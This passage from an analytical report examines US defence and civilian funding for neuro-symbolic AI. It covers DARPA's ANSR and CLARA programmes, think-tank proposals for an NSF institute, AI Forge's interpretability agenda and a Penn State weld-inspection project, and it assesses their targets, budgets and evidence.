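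The announcement cited two early results as grounds for confidence. A system from Anderson and colleagues (2020) learned to control a vehicle through small programs that people can read and verify, and avoided crashes in an environment it had not trained in. Gothoskar and colleagues (2021) used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of objects' positions and orientations, with accuracy 30–40% above the baseline in several cases.

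Part of DARPA's argument is less convincing now than it was in 2022. DARPA said then that the trend towards ever larger models was unsustainable because of the data and computing they need, but larger models have kept improving. Its narrower point, that military systems often have little training data and no access to a data centre, is more convincing.

DARPA also had a practical objection to shields. An earlier programme, Assured Autonomy, had produced monitors that detect when a network leaves familiar conditions and switch the vehicle to a safe fallback. But if the network is brittle, the fallback starts so often that the vehicle stays safe but doesn't complete its mission. The usual repair is to retrain the network, which doesn't guarantee that the defect will go away. ANSR therefore tries to improve the system that the shield protects.

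### A surveillance mission over a city

ANSR's demonstration is a surveillance mission in a crowded city. A soldier marks an area, and an autonomous vehicle has to explore it unaided and build a "common operating picture", a map of safe and dangerous routes and of friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles. At present, soldiers steer a drone and interpret its video themselves. A human supervisor controls the use of the vehicle's "effects payload", a term that can cover weapons.

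DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

- Algorithms and architectures, for tasks such as recognising activities and planning safe movements.
- Specification and assurance, which translates the hybrid system into a form that engineers can analyse and looks for proofs that it meets its specification.
- Platforms and demonstration, which supplies the vehicle, the simulator, the data and the challenge problems.
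- Evaluation, in which a "red team" attacks the other teams' claims with adversarial tests.

The assurance teams are not expected to prove everything. If they can prove that the vehicle avoids collisions in streets at least ten metres wide, DARPA calls those streets the assured region. If the mission also includes narrower alleys, the teams have to either estimate the risk there and tell the operator, or change the specification or the system to enlarge the region. The operator then knows where the guarantee ends, which a single verdict of "verified" would not show.

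DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names eight organisations that develop the algorithms, among them the University of California, Los Angeles, and Carnegie Mellon University. Four of the eight also develop the assurance methods: the research institute SRI, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace. A separate body, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, runs the tests.

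The plan had three phases, lasting 18, 15 and 15 months. The first phase split the mission into three simulated experiments. The system planned safe movements in one, recognised activities while a person guided the vehicle in another, and assembled the map, again with a person guiding, in the third. The movement and map experiments assumed perfect perception, so they left out the step at which the driving model confused pedestrians with red lights. The second phase joins the parts, and the final one moves to live exercises at military sites, with feedback from soldiers.

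### What ANSR counts as trustworthy

DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it withstands both realistic changes in its surroundings and deliberate attacks, has an assurance framework that collects different kinds of evidence about safety and risk, and behaves predictably relative to a specification.

The conditions do not require that a person be able to read the system's working. DARPA does mention transparency in the announcement's section on metrics, but expects it to come from "assurance argumentation and evidence". An opaque network with strong enough evidence could therefore qualify. ANSR funds neuro-symbolic methods mainly because they should be easier to assure, and interpretability is a likely benefit.

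One of the programme's two main numerical targets is a tenfold improvement over current baselines, both for single components and for the complete mission. DARPA projected that the best existing methods would recognise 60% of objects and at most 30–40% of activities. A recognition rate of 60% cannot rise tenfold, so for object recognition the target presumably means cutting the error rate from 40% to 4%.

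The other target is that performance should drop by less than 5% when the evaluators change a scenario, for instance by altering which vehicles appear and how they move. A system that finds 90% of the vehicles in its training scenarios should still find at least about 85% in the altered ones. This target would be a poor test alone, since a system that finds half the vehicles in every scenario would meet it, but it is demanding when combined with the accuracy target. DeepProbLog's driving score fell by far more than 5% under the emergency rule, although that test changed a rule rather than the scene.

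ANSR also measures object classification and activity recognition directly. These scores show whether the system applies labels such as "lorry" correctly, which a score for the whole mission might not show. However, DARPA conceded that trustworthiness is hard to quantify, and asked the evaluators to refine the measures as they went.

### ANSR's budget and results

According to Forecast International, DARPA's June 2025 budget book lists $9.62 million for ANSR in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, or $46.62 million in all. DARPA estimated the 2026 figure before the year began. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* puts SRI's share at $5.4 million.

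Forecast International attributes the sharp fall in 2026 to a reorganisation of the budget and, probably, to the programme nearing its end. DARPA told teams to budget from January 2023, which would put the live exercises between October 2025 and January 2027. The timing is still odd, because most of the live testing would then fall in the year with the least funding. DARPA may have started late, paid for the exercises in advance or scaled them down.

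Few results are public. In February 2026 DARPA's web page for the programme, *ANSR*, still set out the hypothesis and listed no scores for the tenfold or the 5% target. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024), which cites ANSR, concerns the simulated scenarios that such systems need. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* says that the advantages people expect of neuro-symbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples", but this describes the problem that Vanderbilt's project addresses rather than ANSR's results. Only the mission scores could show whether ANSR's hypothesis holds, and DARPA has not released them.

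### CLARA puts the logic inside the learning

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) covers systems made of many AI components, such as a supply chain in which separate models forecast production, allocate trucks and estimate arrival times. DARPA's *CLARA* says that industry usually tacks reasoning components onto a language model or a similar system, and that this gives weak assurance. CLARA aims instead to base the learning itself on logic.

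DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains how tacked-on reasoning differs from the approach the agency wants. Tacked-on reasoning often looks like a model sending requests to an external reasoning system, whereas DARPA wants both the model's training and its inferences to rest on automated reasoning. By this standard, AWS's policy checker and a language model that calls Lean are tacked on. DeepProbLog, whose addition rule helps to train the digit reader, is the kind of system DARPA has in mind. Benjamin Grosof, who manages the programme, uses it in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) to show that learning and reasoning can be combined in this way.

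DARPA's objection applies more to the policy checker than to Lean. Every conversation must be translated anew for the checker, which is only as reliable as that translation. Lean gives nearly complete assurance about a proof, even though it is entirely outside the model that wrote it, because its result is final.

Grosof's example is a targeting system that must not strike too close to a school bus. He wants such guardrails built into the models. A shield around the system could enforce the same rule, but neither approach would help if the detector missed the bus. With the rule built in, training could use it to improve the detector, as the sums improved the digit reader, and the system might propose fewer forbidden strikes for a shield to block.

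Grosof cites a 2015 pilot as evidence for the benefits of explicit rules. He and colleagues ran it on Regulation W, a US rule that limits dealings between banks and their affiliates. He reports that the system was about 1,000 times faster than essentially manual checking and produced about 100 times fewer false alarms. It explained its results with proofs that a compliance officer could inspect line by line. Because the pilot used a legal text whose concepts were already written down, it provides little evidence about rules combined with a neural network that has to recognise things.

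### Phases, teams and targets

CLARA has a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* puts the maximum at $2 million per project for both phases. Some teams develop ways of combining learning and reasoning, and others build a software library that makes the results work together. An independent verification and validation group appointed by DARPA checks the results. The development teams also compete in two hackathons. The winner of each receives about $30,000, which counts towards the $2 million cap.

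DARPA planned to make the awards by June 16, 2026 and to start work on June 22. Neither a list of winning teams nor any first results appear to be public. Even if work started on schedule, the teams would have been working for less than six months by early December 2026, and the first phase would run until September 2027.

The development teams have these targets:

| Measure | First phase | Second phase |
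|---|---|---|
| Verification | proof for every output | the same |
| Error rate | no higher than the state of the art | the same |
| Explanation | at most 10 parts per step | the same |
| Reliability of the combined system | better than the state of the art | the same |
| Methods combined | at least 2 (1 learning, 1 reasoning) | at least 3 (2 learning, 1 reasoning) |
| Computing time | polynomial for inference | polynomial for inference and training |
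| Training data | no target | less than the state of the art |

Grosof defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability, and counts the ability to edit the system as part of explainability. This definition combines properties that may not occur together, but the table at least has separate measures for several of them.

### Proof without loss of accuracy

CLARA requires a system to prove every answer and make no more errors than the best existing system. The verification target and the error target are meant to work together, because a system could easily prove all its outputs by giving only trivial ones, or be accurate without proving anything.

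The proof shows that an answer follows from the rules and the network's output. If the network wrongly detects a fracture on a scan and the rules require a cast for fractures, the program can still prove "cast". This mistake should show up in the error rate, because the patient didn't need a cast. But the driving model could prove every action from wrong concepts and still have an error rate of zero.

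CLARA's reliability target offers some protection because it covers decisions "including on edge cases", so evaluators who thought of the ambulance could include it. The target uses AUROC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, or a similar measure. But this again scores the decisions, and none of CLARA's targets scores the concepts, whereas ANSR does score objects and activities. When an applicant asked who would connect the network's outputs to the symbols, DARPA replied only that the development teams' techniques could address it.

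An applicant pointed out that reasoning with probabilities gives guarantees only if the network's probabilities are accurate, and asked how likely it must be that terrorists are using a school before a target may include a school bus. DARPA answered that it wants inferences to include information about their uncertainty, such as upper and lower bounds. DPNL already produces such bounds for digit sums. They are correct given the network's probabilities, so they don't help when the network is overconfident, as DeepProbLog was about its concepts. Bounds also don't settle what risk to a school bus is acceptable, which is not a question for a reasoning program.

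### Ten parts per step

An explanation in CLARA is a proof that readers can expand layer by layer. Suppose a targeting system advises against a strike. Expanding that conclusion might show that a school bus is 40 metres from the target and that a rule forbids strikes within 100 metres of a school bus. Expanding the statement about the bus might show the positions the detector gave for the bus and the target, and the calculation of the distance between them. No step may expand into more than ten parts.

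The rule limits how much a person sees at once, but hardly limits the total. With ten parts per step, three layers can hold 1,000 statements at the bottom, and six layers can hold a million. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 has about 17 million lines, and would fit into eight layers if someone could divide it this way. A reader could reach any line in eight steps, but would never read the whole proof. This is useful to an auditor who already suspects a particular fact, but less useful to one who has to find the error.

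This limit lets a program measure explainability, but the experiments on the Island Game and on family relations suggest that it measures the wrong thing. The seven-clause rule that made people play worse would meet the limit, and so would the short definition of "ancestor" that students found hard to use. The limit may work better for CLARA's purpose, because those participants had to learn a general rule and apply it themselves, which is harder than following the proof of one answer. Only a test with people would establish whether it does.

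DARPA has made it unlikely that the development teams will run such a test. An applicant asked whether automated proofs would be enough to demonstrate strong explainability to humans, or whether teams should plan to seek approval from an institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research on human subjects. DARPA said it did not expect teams outside the validation group to need such plans. Any such test would therefore fall to the validation group, but Grosof lists that group's tasks as validating results and preparing hackathon scenarios, and mentions no experiment on users.

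The omission is strange because the programme's explanations are meant for subject experts with no training in logic. The validation group could plant a false fact in half of the proofs and count how many a group of compliance officers find with and without the layered explanation. The experiment could be small, like those by Ai and colleagues, which each analysed fewer than 150 people.

### From 2^600 numbers to 61,440

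Exact reasoning with probabilities can take impossibly long, as the digit sums showed. CLARA requires reasoning to run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Doubling the input quadruples the number of steps for a method that takes n² steps, but squares it for one that takes 2ⁿ.

Grosof illustrates how structure can help with 600 statements, each true or false. A table that gives the probability of every combination needs 2^600 entries, which is more than 10^180. No computer could store it. Now suppose the statements fall into 60 groups of 10, and that knowing about one group tells you nothing about the others. Each group needs a table of 2^10 = 1,024 entries, so the total is

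60 × 2^10 = 61,440.

To find the probability of any combination of all 600 statements, the program looks up one entry per group and multiplies the 60 numbers. (Grosof gives the same size for a structure that adds functions of the group probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.)

The saving depends on the groups being small. For n statements in groups of k, the number of entries is (n/k) × 2^k. With groups of 20 it rises to about 31 million, and with groups of 30 to about 21 billion. The saving depends even more on the groups being independent. The columns of a long sum are nearly independent, since only the carries link them, but a Sudoku can't easily be divided this way.

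Someone also has to find the groups. An applicant objected that in real applications the structure is often unknown or changes with the data, and that learning it might again require exponential computation. DARPA replied that learning the structure is one of the challenges it expects teams to take on, and disagreed that it must be intractable. Both can be right, because no known method is fast for every problem, but the problems that matter to a supply chain may well have a structure that a program can learn.

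Grosof also proposes letting the program leave some questions unanswered. Restraint, a technique in the rule system ErgoAI, gives a statement the value "undefined" when working it out is not worth the effort. This could keep computing time polynomial, but programs could then meet the target easily by leaving questions unanswered. AWS's checker almost never approved a wrong answer, partly because it approved so few answers. CLARA's evaluators will need to decide how "undefined" results count towards the error rate.

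Polynomial time is also a loose standard in practice. A program that takes n⁶ steps for n statements meets it, but would run for about a year and a half on 600 statements at a billion steps a second.

### Counting methods and examples

The target for combined methods counts kinds of AI, such as neural networks, regression and logic programs, but does not measure how much each contributes. DeepProbLog joins a neural network to probabilistic logic, so it would apparently already meet the first-phase target. The second phase requires another kind of learning, and the hackathons require wider combinations. Grosof's sketch of a hackathon problem divides a strike into tasks that include recognising a target, checking the rules of engagement and choosing a weapon, with a different method for each.

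DARPA uses a list to decide which methods count as automated reasoning. When an applicant asked whether automated reasoning can be assumed to work on symbolic variables, the agency answered that AI researchers have no well-agreed definition of "symbolic" and referred to the kinds named in its solicitation, which include logic programs, classical logic and answer set programs. It classes language models as neural networks. By using a list, DARPA avoids the dispute over whether a Python interpreter is symbolic, and teams have to make a case for any unlisted method they want to use.

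In the second phase, the systems should need less training data than the state of the art to reach the same level on a new task. Users may supply rules in place of examples, so, as with NeurASP, part of any saving will come from knowledge that a person wrote down. The target doesn't include the time that person spent. DARPA has limited this problem by telling teams not to assume that the rules will be given, and the programme includes learning rules from data.

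### Who chooses the test

Each development team proposes its own application and data, and the existing systems it will try to beat. The validation group checks the results and helps decide what counts as the state of the art. One applicant asked whether teams had to choose a deep problem, unlike adding handwritten digits, and DARPA let the teams decide how deep it should be. Another worried that teams would tailor their systems to the validation group's hackathon scenarios. DARPA replied that the hackathons make up only part of one of six metrics, and that most of the others concern the teams' own applications.

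CLARA gives teams an incentive to tailor tasks to their methods, which Delvecchio and colleagues found researchers in this field often do. The application must be relevant to DARPA's mission and come with an established benchmark. But the reliability target sets no minimum improvement, so a team could meet it with a tiny gain on a well-chosen problem. ANSR is stricter, with a common mission, a tenfold target and evaluators who try to break the system.

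The validation group's independence is uncertain too. Grosof says the group may start work before the development teams and build a general reasoning system for them to use. If it does, it will be testing systems that contain its own software.

However, $2 million cannot pay for a city-scale exercise, and CLARA is exploratory research. *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports DARPA's view that existing systems give only "preliminary hope" that the approach will work. Letting each team show what its method can do is reasonable for exploratory research, though the results will be hard to compare.

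### SOLIR and the size of the bets

Other defence money supports still more basic work. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, October 2026) describes SOLIR, a five-year university project worth $7.5 million. Salim El Rouayheb of Rutgers University leads it, with partners at the University of Maryland, the University of Illinois Chicago, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Drexel University. Maryland's part is worth up to $1.4 million.

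SOLIR applies information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can be compressed, to ontologies, which are organised descriptions of the concepts and relationships in a subject. A rescue drone with a weak radio link, for example, could not send all its knowledge to other drones. The researchers want to know how far such knowledge can be compressed before the drones draw wrong conclusions. They plan to release open-source software and try it on autonomous systems and emergency response.

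| Funding | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR, whole programme | $46.6 million | 4 years | $11.7 million |
| SOLIR, whole project | $7.5 million | 5 years | $1.5 million |
| CLARA, one team | up to $2 million | 2 years | up to $1 million |

The defence department spends far more on the neural systems that these projects are meant to improve. In June 2025 its AI office gave OpenAI a contract for prototypes worth up to $200 million, more than four times ANSR's entire four-year budget. It made equivalent awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Forecast International takes ANSR as a sign that DARPA doubts whether neural networks alone will be enough. The difference in spending suggests that the department is funding this work as a hedge in case they are not.

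## Proposals for a US neuro-symbolic institute and what the government funded

ANSR and CLARA serve military needs. In *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*, a 2025 report for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, Vincent Carchidi argues that civilian agencies should fund neuro-symbolic AI too, because he expects it to succeed machine learning as the dominant approach. In March 2025, he and Mohammed Soliman made similar recommendations for the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, in *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The government had issued the request for information (RFI) to ask the public what its AI Action Plan should contain.

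### Two proposals with a shared author

| | New Lines Institute | Middle East Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | the federal working group on AI research should give priority to neuro-symbolic AI | the same group should make a long-term investment in DARPA's neuro-symbolic research |
| New institute | National Science Foundation (NSF), for a critical sector such as health care, about $20 million over five years | NSF, for clinical uses, no budget given |
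| Basic research | Congress should reverse cuts at NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the defence department | sustained investment, no amount given |
| Capability | export controls in proportion to what AI systems can do | new measures of capability besides computing power |

NSF already funds a network of National AI Research Institutes, in which universities and their partners work on a shared theme. There were 27 in 2023. Carchidi puts the total investment at $500 billion but must mean $500 million, since 27 institutes at $20 million each would cost $540 million.

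He wants the institute to work with companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind, and to concentrate on uses where current methods fall short, such as diagnosis and mental health counselling. He does not want it to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all kinds of tasks. At $4 million a year, it would cost less than 1% of the $531 million that NSF requested for AI research in fiscal year 2024.

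Export controls rely heavily on computing power as a sign of what a system can do. Adding symbolic methods could make computing power a poor guide to capability, so Carchidi and Soliman want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop other measures. For example, a regulator who looked only at computing power would have ranked the less capable of the two Tufts robot controllers above the more capable one.

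Neuro-symbolic AI is only a small part of the Middle East Institute's response, which also covers chip exports to the Gulf states, solar power from space and permits for data centres.

Carchidi wrote or co-wrote both proposals, so their agreement doesn't show wide support. The best independent evidence he cites is a 2023 call for new NSF institutes, which listed neuro-symbolic AI as one possible way to build systems that understand concepts, take instructions and respect facts. He also cites a $139,999 grant that NSF awarded in 2021 to Amit Sheth of the University of South Carolina, whose application called neuro-symbolic AI the foundation of the third wave. This evidence is less independent, because an article Sheth co-wrote is the main support for the clinical focus in the Middle East Institute's response, and Carchidi names Sheth's university as a possible partner for the institute.

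### Limits that newer models have overcome

Carchidi argues that machine learning has basic limits, that the government should fund risky research that companies pass over, and that leading the next wave of AI would give the United States a more lasting advantage than controlling chips.

His evidence for the limits comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of standard block-stacking problems but only 37.3% of a randomised version. Fast Downward, a symbolic planner, solved them all at a fraction of the cost. This contrast largely disappeared in later tests by Corrêa and colleagues, where Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner and did nearly as well on tasks with randomised names.

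The same thing happened with ARC-AGI, a series of tests of how well a system adapts to unfamiliar puzzles. Carchidi reported scores of 9% for GPT-4o and 21% for o1-preview on the first version. When OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%, he attributed much of the gain to heavy computing and to training on the public examples. GPT-6 Astra has since outperformed the median human tester on nearly all of ARC-AGI-3.

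Carchidi also notes that François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, considers o3 already neuro-symbolic. If so, the argument becomes very hard to test, because advocates can blame every failure on machine learning and credit every success to a symbolic part that outsiders can't see. A fair test would require deciding beforehand which systems count as neuro-symbolic.

Carchidi's point about guarantees has held up much better, because a separate program still has to check a language model's plans. That is a good reason to fund checkers, and the proofs of 2026 show how valuable one can be. The case for expecting a new kind of AI to replace the current kind is weaker, because developers can attach a checker to existing models.

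Many researchers shared his doubts about scale. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 panel report on the future of the field. About three-quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and just over 60% thought human-level reasoning would require a large share of symbolic methods.

Respondents chose to take part, and most were academics, so the sample may not represent the people who build the largest models. The survey also came before the mathematical results of 2026, which might have changed some answers. Its questions concerned how capable AI could become, so the answers don't establish whether respondents wanted symbolic methods for assurance. Someone could expect scale to produce human-level reasoning and still want those methods, or the reverse.

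### Where private money goes

By Carchidi's figures, private investors put $67.2 billion into AI in the United States in 2023, about 37 times the $1.8 billion that federal agencies allocated to AI research. In 2025 the largest companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI and data centres.

Private companies do fund neuro-symbolic AI. Carchidi's own examples of its success include AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built, and Cicero, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Amazon sells a policy checker built on a solver, and the startups Harmonic and Axiom base their mathematical systems on Lean.

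Investors also fund attempts to understand neural networks directly. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire, which studies how networks work internally, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, although the headline gives the amount as $125 million. Goodfire says it found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining what a network had learned from medical data.

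The case for public money is therefore strongest for work that is hard to sell. A company that offers readable explanations has little reason to publish an experiment showing that they make users worse at a task, as the explanations in the Island Game did. Few companies would pay to test whether a driving model's label "pedestrian" actually corresponds to pedestrians if the model's actions already look right. Both proposals call for explainable and reliable systems, but not for these experiments, which would cost little compared with building a large model.

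### Export controls and a lead in the next wave

Carchidi hopes that export controls will hold back Chinese machine learning long enough for American researchers to develop neuro-symbolic AI, so that Chinese companies remain in the second wave of AI.

This plan conflicts with one of neuro-symbolic AI's main attractions, the prospect of systems that need much less data and computing. If the systems do need much less, restricting chips will do less to stop others from building them. Most of the methods are also in published papers, often with free software, so they are harder to keep inside a country than chips are. China already funds research on explainable next-generation AI. The United States might still benefit from being first, but probably through trained researchers and better products rather than by keeping the methods from its rivals.

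### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

The US government has reacted to a foreign AI programme before. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project to build computers designed for logic programming. In their book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck urged Americans to respond. According to Carchidi, the Japanese project strongly influenced Congress when it considered DARPA's plan for a Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983.

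| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Proposed NSF institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1982–1992 | 1983–1993 | five years |
| Cost | over 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million | about $1 billion | about $20 million |
| Aim | fast parallel computers for logical inference | machine intelligence for military uses, including a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for pilots | neuro-symbolic methods for a critical sector |
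| Outcome | working machines that found few buyers | useful advances in vision and speech, but no general system | not funded |

The Japanese researchers built parallel machines that could make logical inferences at high speed. But ordinary computers kept getting faster and cheaper, so few customers had a reason to buy specialised ones. Carchidi says that cheap computers also destroyed the American market for expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human experts, because those systems needed special hardware.

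Strategic Computing's leaders also disagreed about how to develop the technology. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought applications would follow once the basic technology existed. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought working on specific applications would produce the technology. Congress approved both kinds of project. The plan relied on progress in one area to support another, so a vehicle that needed better vision, faster chips and smarter planning would be delayed if any one of them was late. DARPA had reduced its ambitions by 1988.

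Carchidi concludes that governments shouldn't invest too heavily in one approach or promise general intelligence. The institute he proposes is small enough to fit that lesson. It would work on a single sector, and Strategic Computing cost about 25 times as much per year, even before adjusting for inflation.

However, both old programmes were bets on symbolic AI, and their supporters were as confident in it as today's companies are in scale. Calling neuro-symbolic AI the next dominant paradigm is the same kind of forecast. The history supports funding several approaches and comparing them, but not giving one of them priority, as Carchidi urges the government to do.

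The annual evaluations comparing systems may have been the most useful part of Strategic Computing. DARPA and the government's standards bureau ran them, and companies and universities took part. Although the programme was founded on enthusiasm for expert systems, common tests in speech recognition helped statistical methods overtake handwritten rules. A neuro-symbolic institute could also help show where other methods work better if it tested its systems against the best purely neural ones on tasks that neither side had chosen.

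### What the national plans adopted

Carchidi and Soliman's response was one of more than 10,000 public comments on the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan doesn't name neuro-symbolic AI. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), it prioritizes interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human direction) and robustness (withstanding attacks). Neuro-symbolic systems could help with all three, but so could better tools for studying neural networks.

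The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* also calls for a new national strategic plan for AI research, to foster "the next generation of AI breakthroughs". The American Institute of Physics reports that the strategic plan is meant to emphasise theoretical and experimental research as well as interpretability. The NSF had asked for public comments on it in April 2025. When the House committee described the process in January 2026, it mentioned the comments but no finished plan.

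Later documents follow the same pattern. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) covers a memo that puts AI among the top priorities for fiscal year 2027 research budgets, including work on new architectures, using less data and interpretability. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, makes AI and autonomy one of three battlefield priorities. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* gives the strategy's 12 AI subfields, which include "planning and reasoning" and "interpretability and control" but not neuro-symbolic AI. The list isn't meant to be complete, and more detailed strategies for each technology are due to follow.

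Agencies can still fund a method that is left off a list. DARPA's $46.6 million budget for ANSR alone was more than twice the cost of Carchidi's proposed institute. Carchidi and Soliman point out that a 2023 budget document already listed ANSR under the federal goal of safe and secure AI. They wanted the government to fund such work for its capabilities as well as its safety, but the plans since then don't include that instruction.

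NSF did create new institutes. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, released as soon as the Action Plan appeared, promised some for foundational AI and for fields such as health and education. Days later NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub to connect them. One institute, led by Brown University, received $20 million to work on trustworthy AI assistants, with mental health as a major application. The amount and the field are very close to Carchidi's proposal, but NSF specified a problem to solve and left the method open, so the researchers can use symbolic methods only where they help.

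The request for new capability measures was also only partly met. The Action Plan recommends a national effort to evaluate AI systems' performance and reliability, which would provide evidence of capability besides computing power. But it does not ask NIST for measures designed for systems whose abilities come partly from written rules.

### AI Forge and the option of explaining existing models

The Action Plan's research priorities led to AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models. Universities carry out the research, and AI companies are supposed to give them access to large models and computing. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's research agenda from June 2026, covers interpretability, control and robustness but doesn't mention neuro-symbolic AI.

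The interpretability part sets five challenges:

- Find the mechanisms inside a model that cause its decisions, and use them to predict how it will behave under stress.
- Trace a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.
- Generate explanations automatically for different kinds of user, and keep checking that they are true.
- Show how an AI agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory.
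- Evaluate AI research that goes beyond what human experts can judge.

The word "cause" is important in the first challenge. Take the glass jar that the recycling plant's network mistook for a battery because of its label. Many existing tools would show that the label mattered in some way, but to establish a cause, researchers would find the part of the network that responds to written words, switch it off, and run the photograph again. If the network then classifies the jar as a bottle, and does the same with other labelled jars, they have good evidence that reading the label produced the mistake. They can also predict that a jar labelled "can" will be misclassified.

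A symbolic trace starts only where this explanation ends, so the two methods complement each other. They compete for funding, though, and AI Forge's approach has a large practical advantage because it applies to the models that companies and armed forces already want to use. A neuro-symbolic replacement would first have to match those models' abilities, and people would have to write its rules or find a way for it to learn them. The weakness of AI Forge's approach is that an explanation of a large network, unlike a solver's trace, remains a hypothesis supported only by the experiments researchers have run. Even after the test with the labelled jar, they might have missed a second mechanism that matters only in poor light. DARPA itself warns that automated explanations could be fluent but false and lead people to trust a model too much.

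AI Forge improves on CLARA, whose target for explanations covers only their size, by requiring methods suited to "specific user roles" and benchmarks based on real missions. Its agenda does not require trials with people, but a benchmark that tests whether operators anticipate a model's failures would be much closer to the purpose of the explanations than a measure of their size.

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies underfund these problems because the work has no immediate commercial payoff. Goodfire's fundraising suggests that this is only partly true of interpretability. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* reprints a defence department announcement that puts AI Forge at $40 million, just over a quarter of what Goodfire raised in one round. DARPA's argument is more plausible for military problems, such as tracing the failure of an agent that works with classified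 data.

Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, described the projects in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* as lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a limit of $1.5 million for the first round, so $40 million would pay for about 26 projects of that size if all of it went to projects. In August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so it is too early to compare results with those of neuro-symbolic programmes.

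The agenda for the second round, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, adds AI assurance as a fourth area, which includes checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. Proof checkers such as Lean would be an obvious tool for checking mathematical results, so AI Forge may yet use symbolic methods to verify what neural models produce.

### A neurosymbolic system for welders

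One civilian programme, the US energy department's Genesis Mission to speed up science and engineering with AI, has funded neuro-symbolic AI by name. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes a project at the university that the Genesis Mission supports. The project was announced in November 2026, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is providing expertise on neurosymbolic methods. The researchers are building systems for inspecting welds at a small Pennsylvania manufacturer and reorganising an assembly line at General Motors.

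At present a person inspects the welds by eye, and experienced welders are retiring. The new system would work in four steps:

1. A neural network examines an image of a weld and reports a defect, such as porosity (small gas holes in the metal).
2. The system looks up porosity in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that the researchers build from welding rules and standards.
3. The graph links porosity to possible causes, including an electrode that travels too fast.
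4. The system recommends a slower speed, and a welder decides whether to make the change.

People can edit the rules without retraining the network, as they can in the report's other systems of this design. The concepts are also easier to check than many others, because an inspector can look at the same weld or cut it open.

The graph alone may not identify the right cause, because voltage can also lead to porosity. To choose between them, the system would need to know the machine's settings and perhaps how often each cause occurs. If it reported the first link it found, the explanation would be readable and supported by a standard, but wrong for this weld. The system would also repeat any mistake the network made, such as reporting a harmless mark as porosity.

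The project could supply evidence that the field badly needs, because its users are working engineers and welders. A state assistance programme will measure energy use at the workshops before and after they adopt the tools, but that won't show whether the explanations help. The researchers could test this by including some wrong recommendations and counting how many the welders reject with and without explanations.

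Penn State doesn't give the size of the award. In July 2026, UW–Madison received five of the 278 awards in the first phase of the Genesis programme, each worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. If Penn State's award is similar, it is enough to build a prototype but much less than a five-year institute would cost.

### The budget for basic research

Carchidi's call for more basic research money has fared worst with the administration. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* (2026) reports that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut NSF by more than half, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. AI spending is an exception to the decline. Adam Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) describes a hearing at which the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, faced questions about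 the cuts while the government promised $5 billion for AI in science.

That money is mainly for using AI to make discoveries rather than for research into new kinds of AI. The two can overlap, as in the Penn State project, where researchers have to develop a neuro-symbolic method to inspect welds. A mathematician studying why concepts lose their intended meanings would find it harder to qualify for the money.

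Congress sets the final amounts. The year before, it rejected a similar request, giving NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026 instead of the $3.9 billion the administration had asked for. The requests therefore show the administration's priorities better than they show what NSF can spend, but a university deciding whether to hire researchers for five years still has to consider the risk of a cut.

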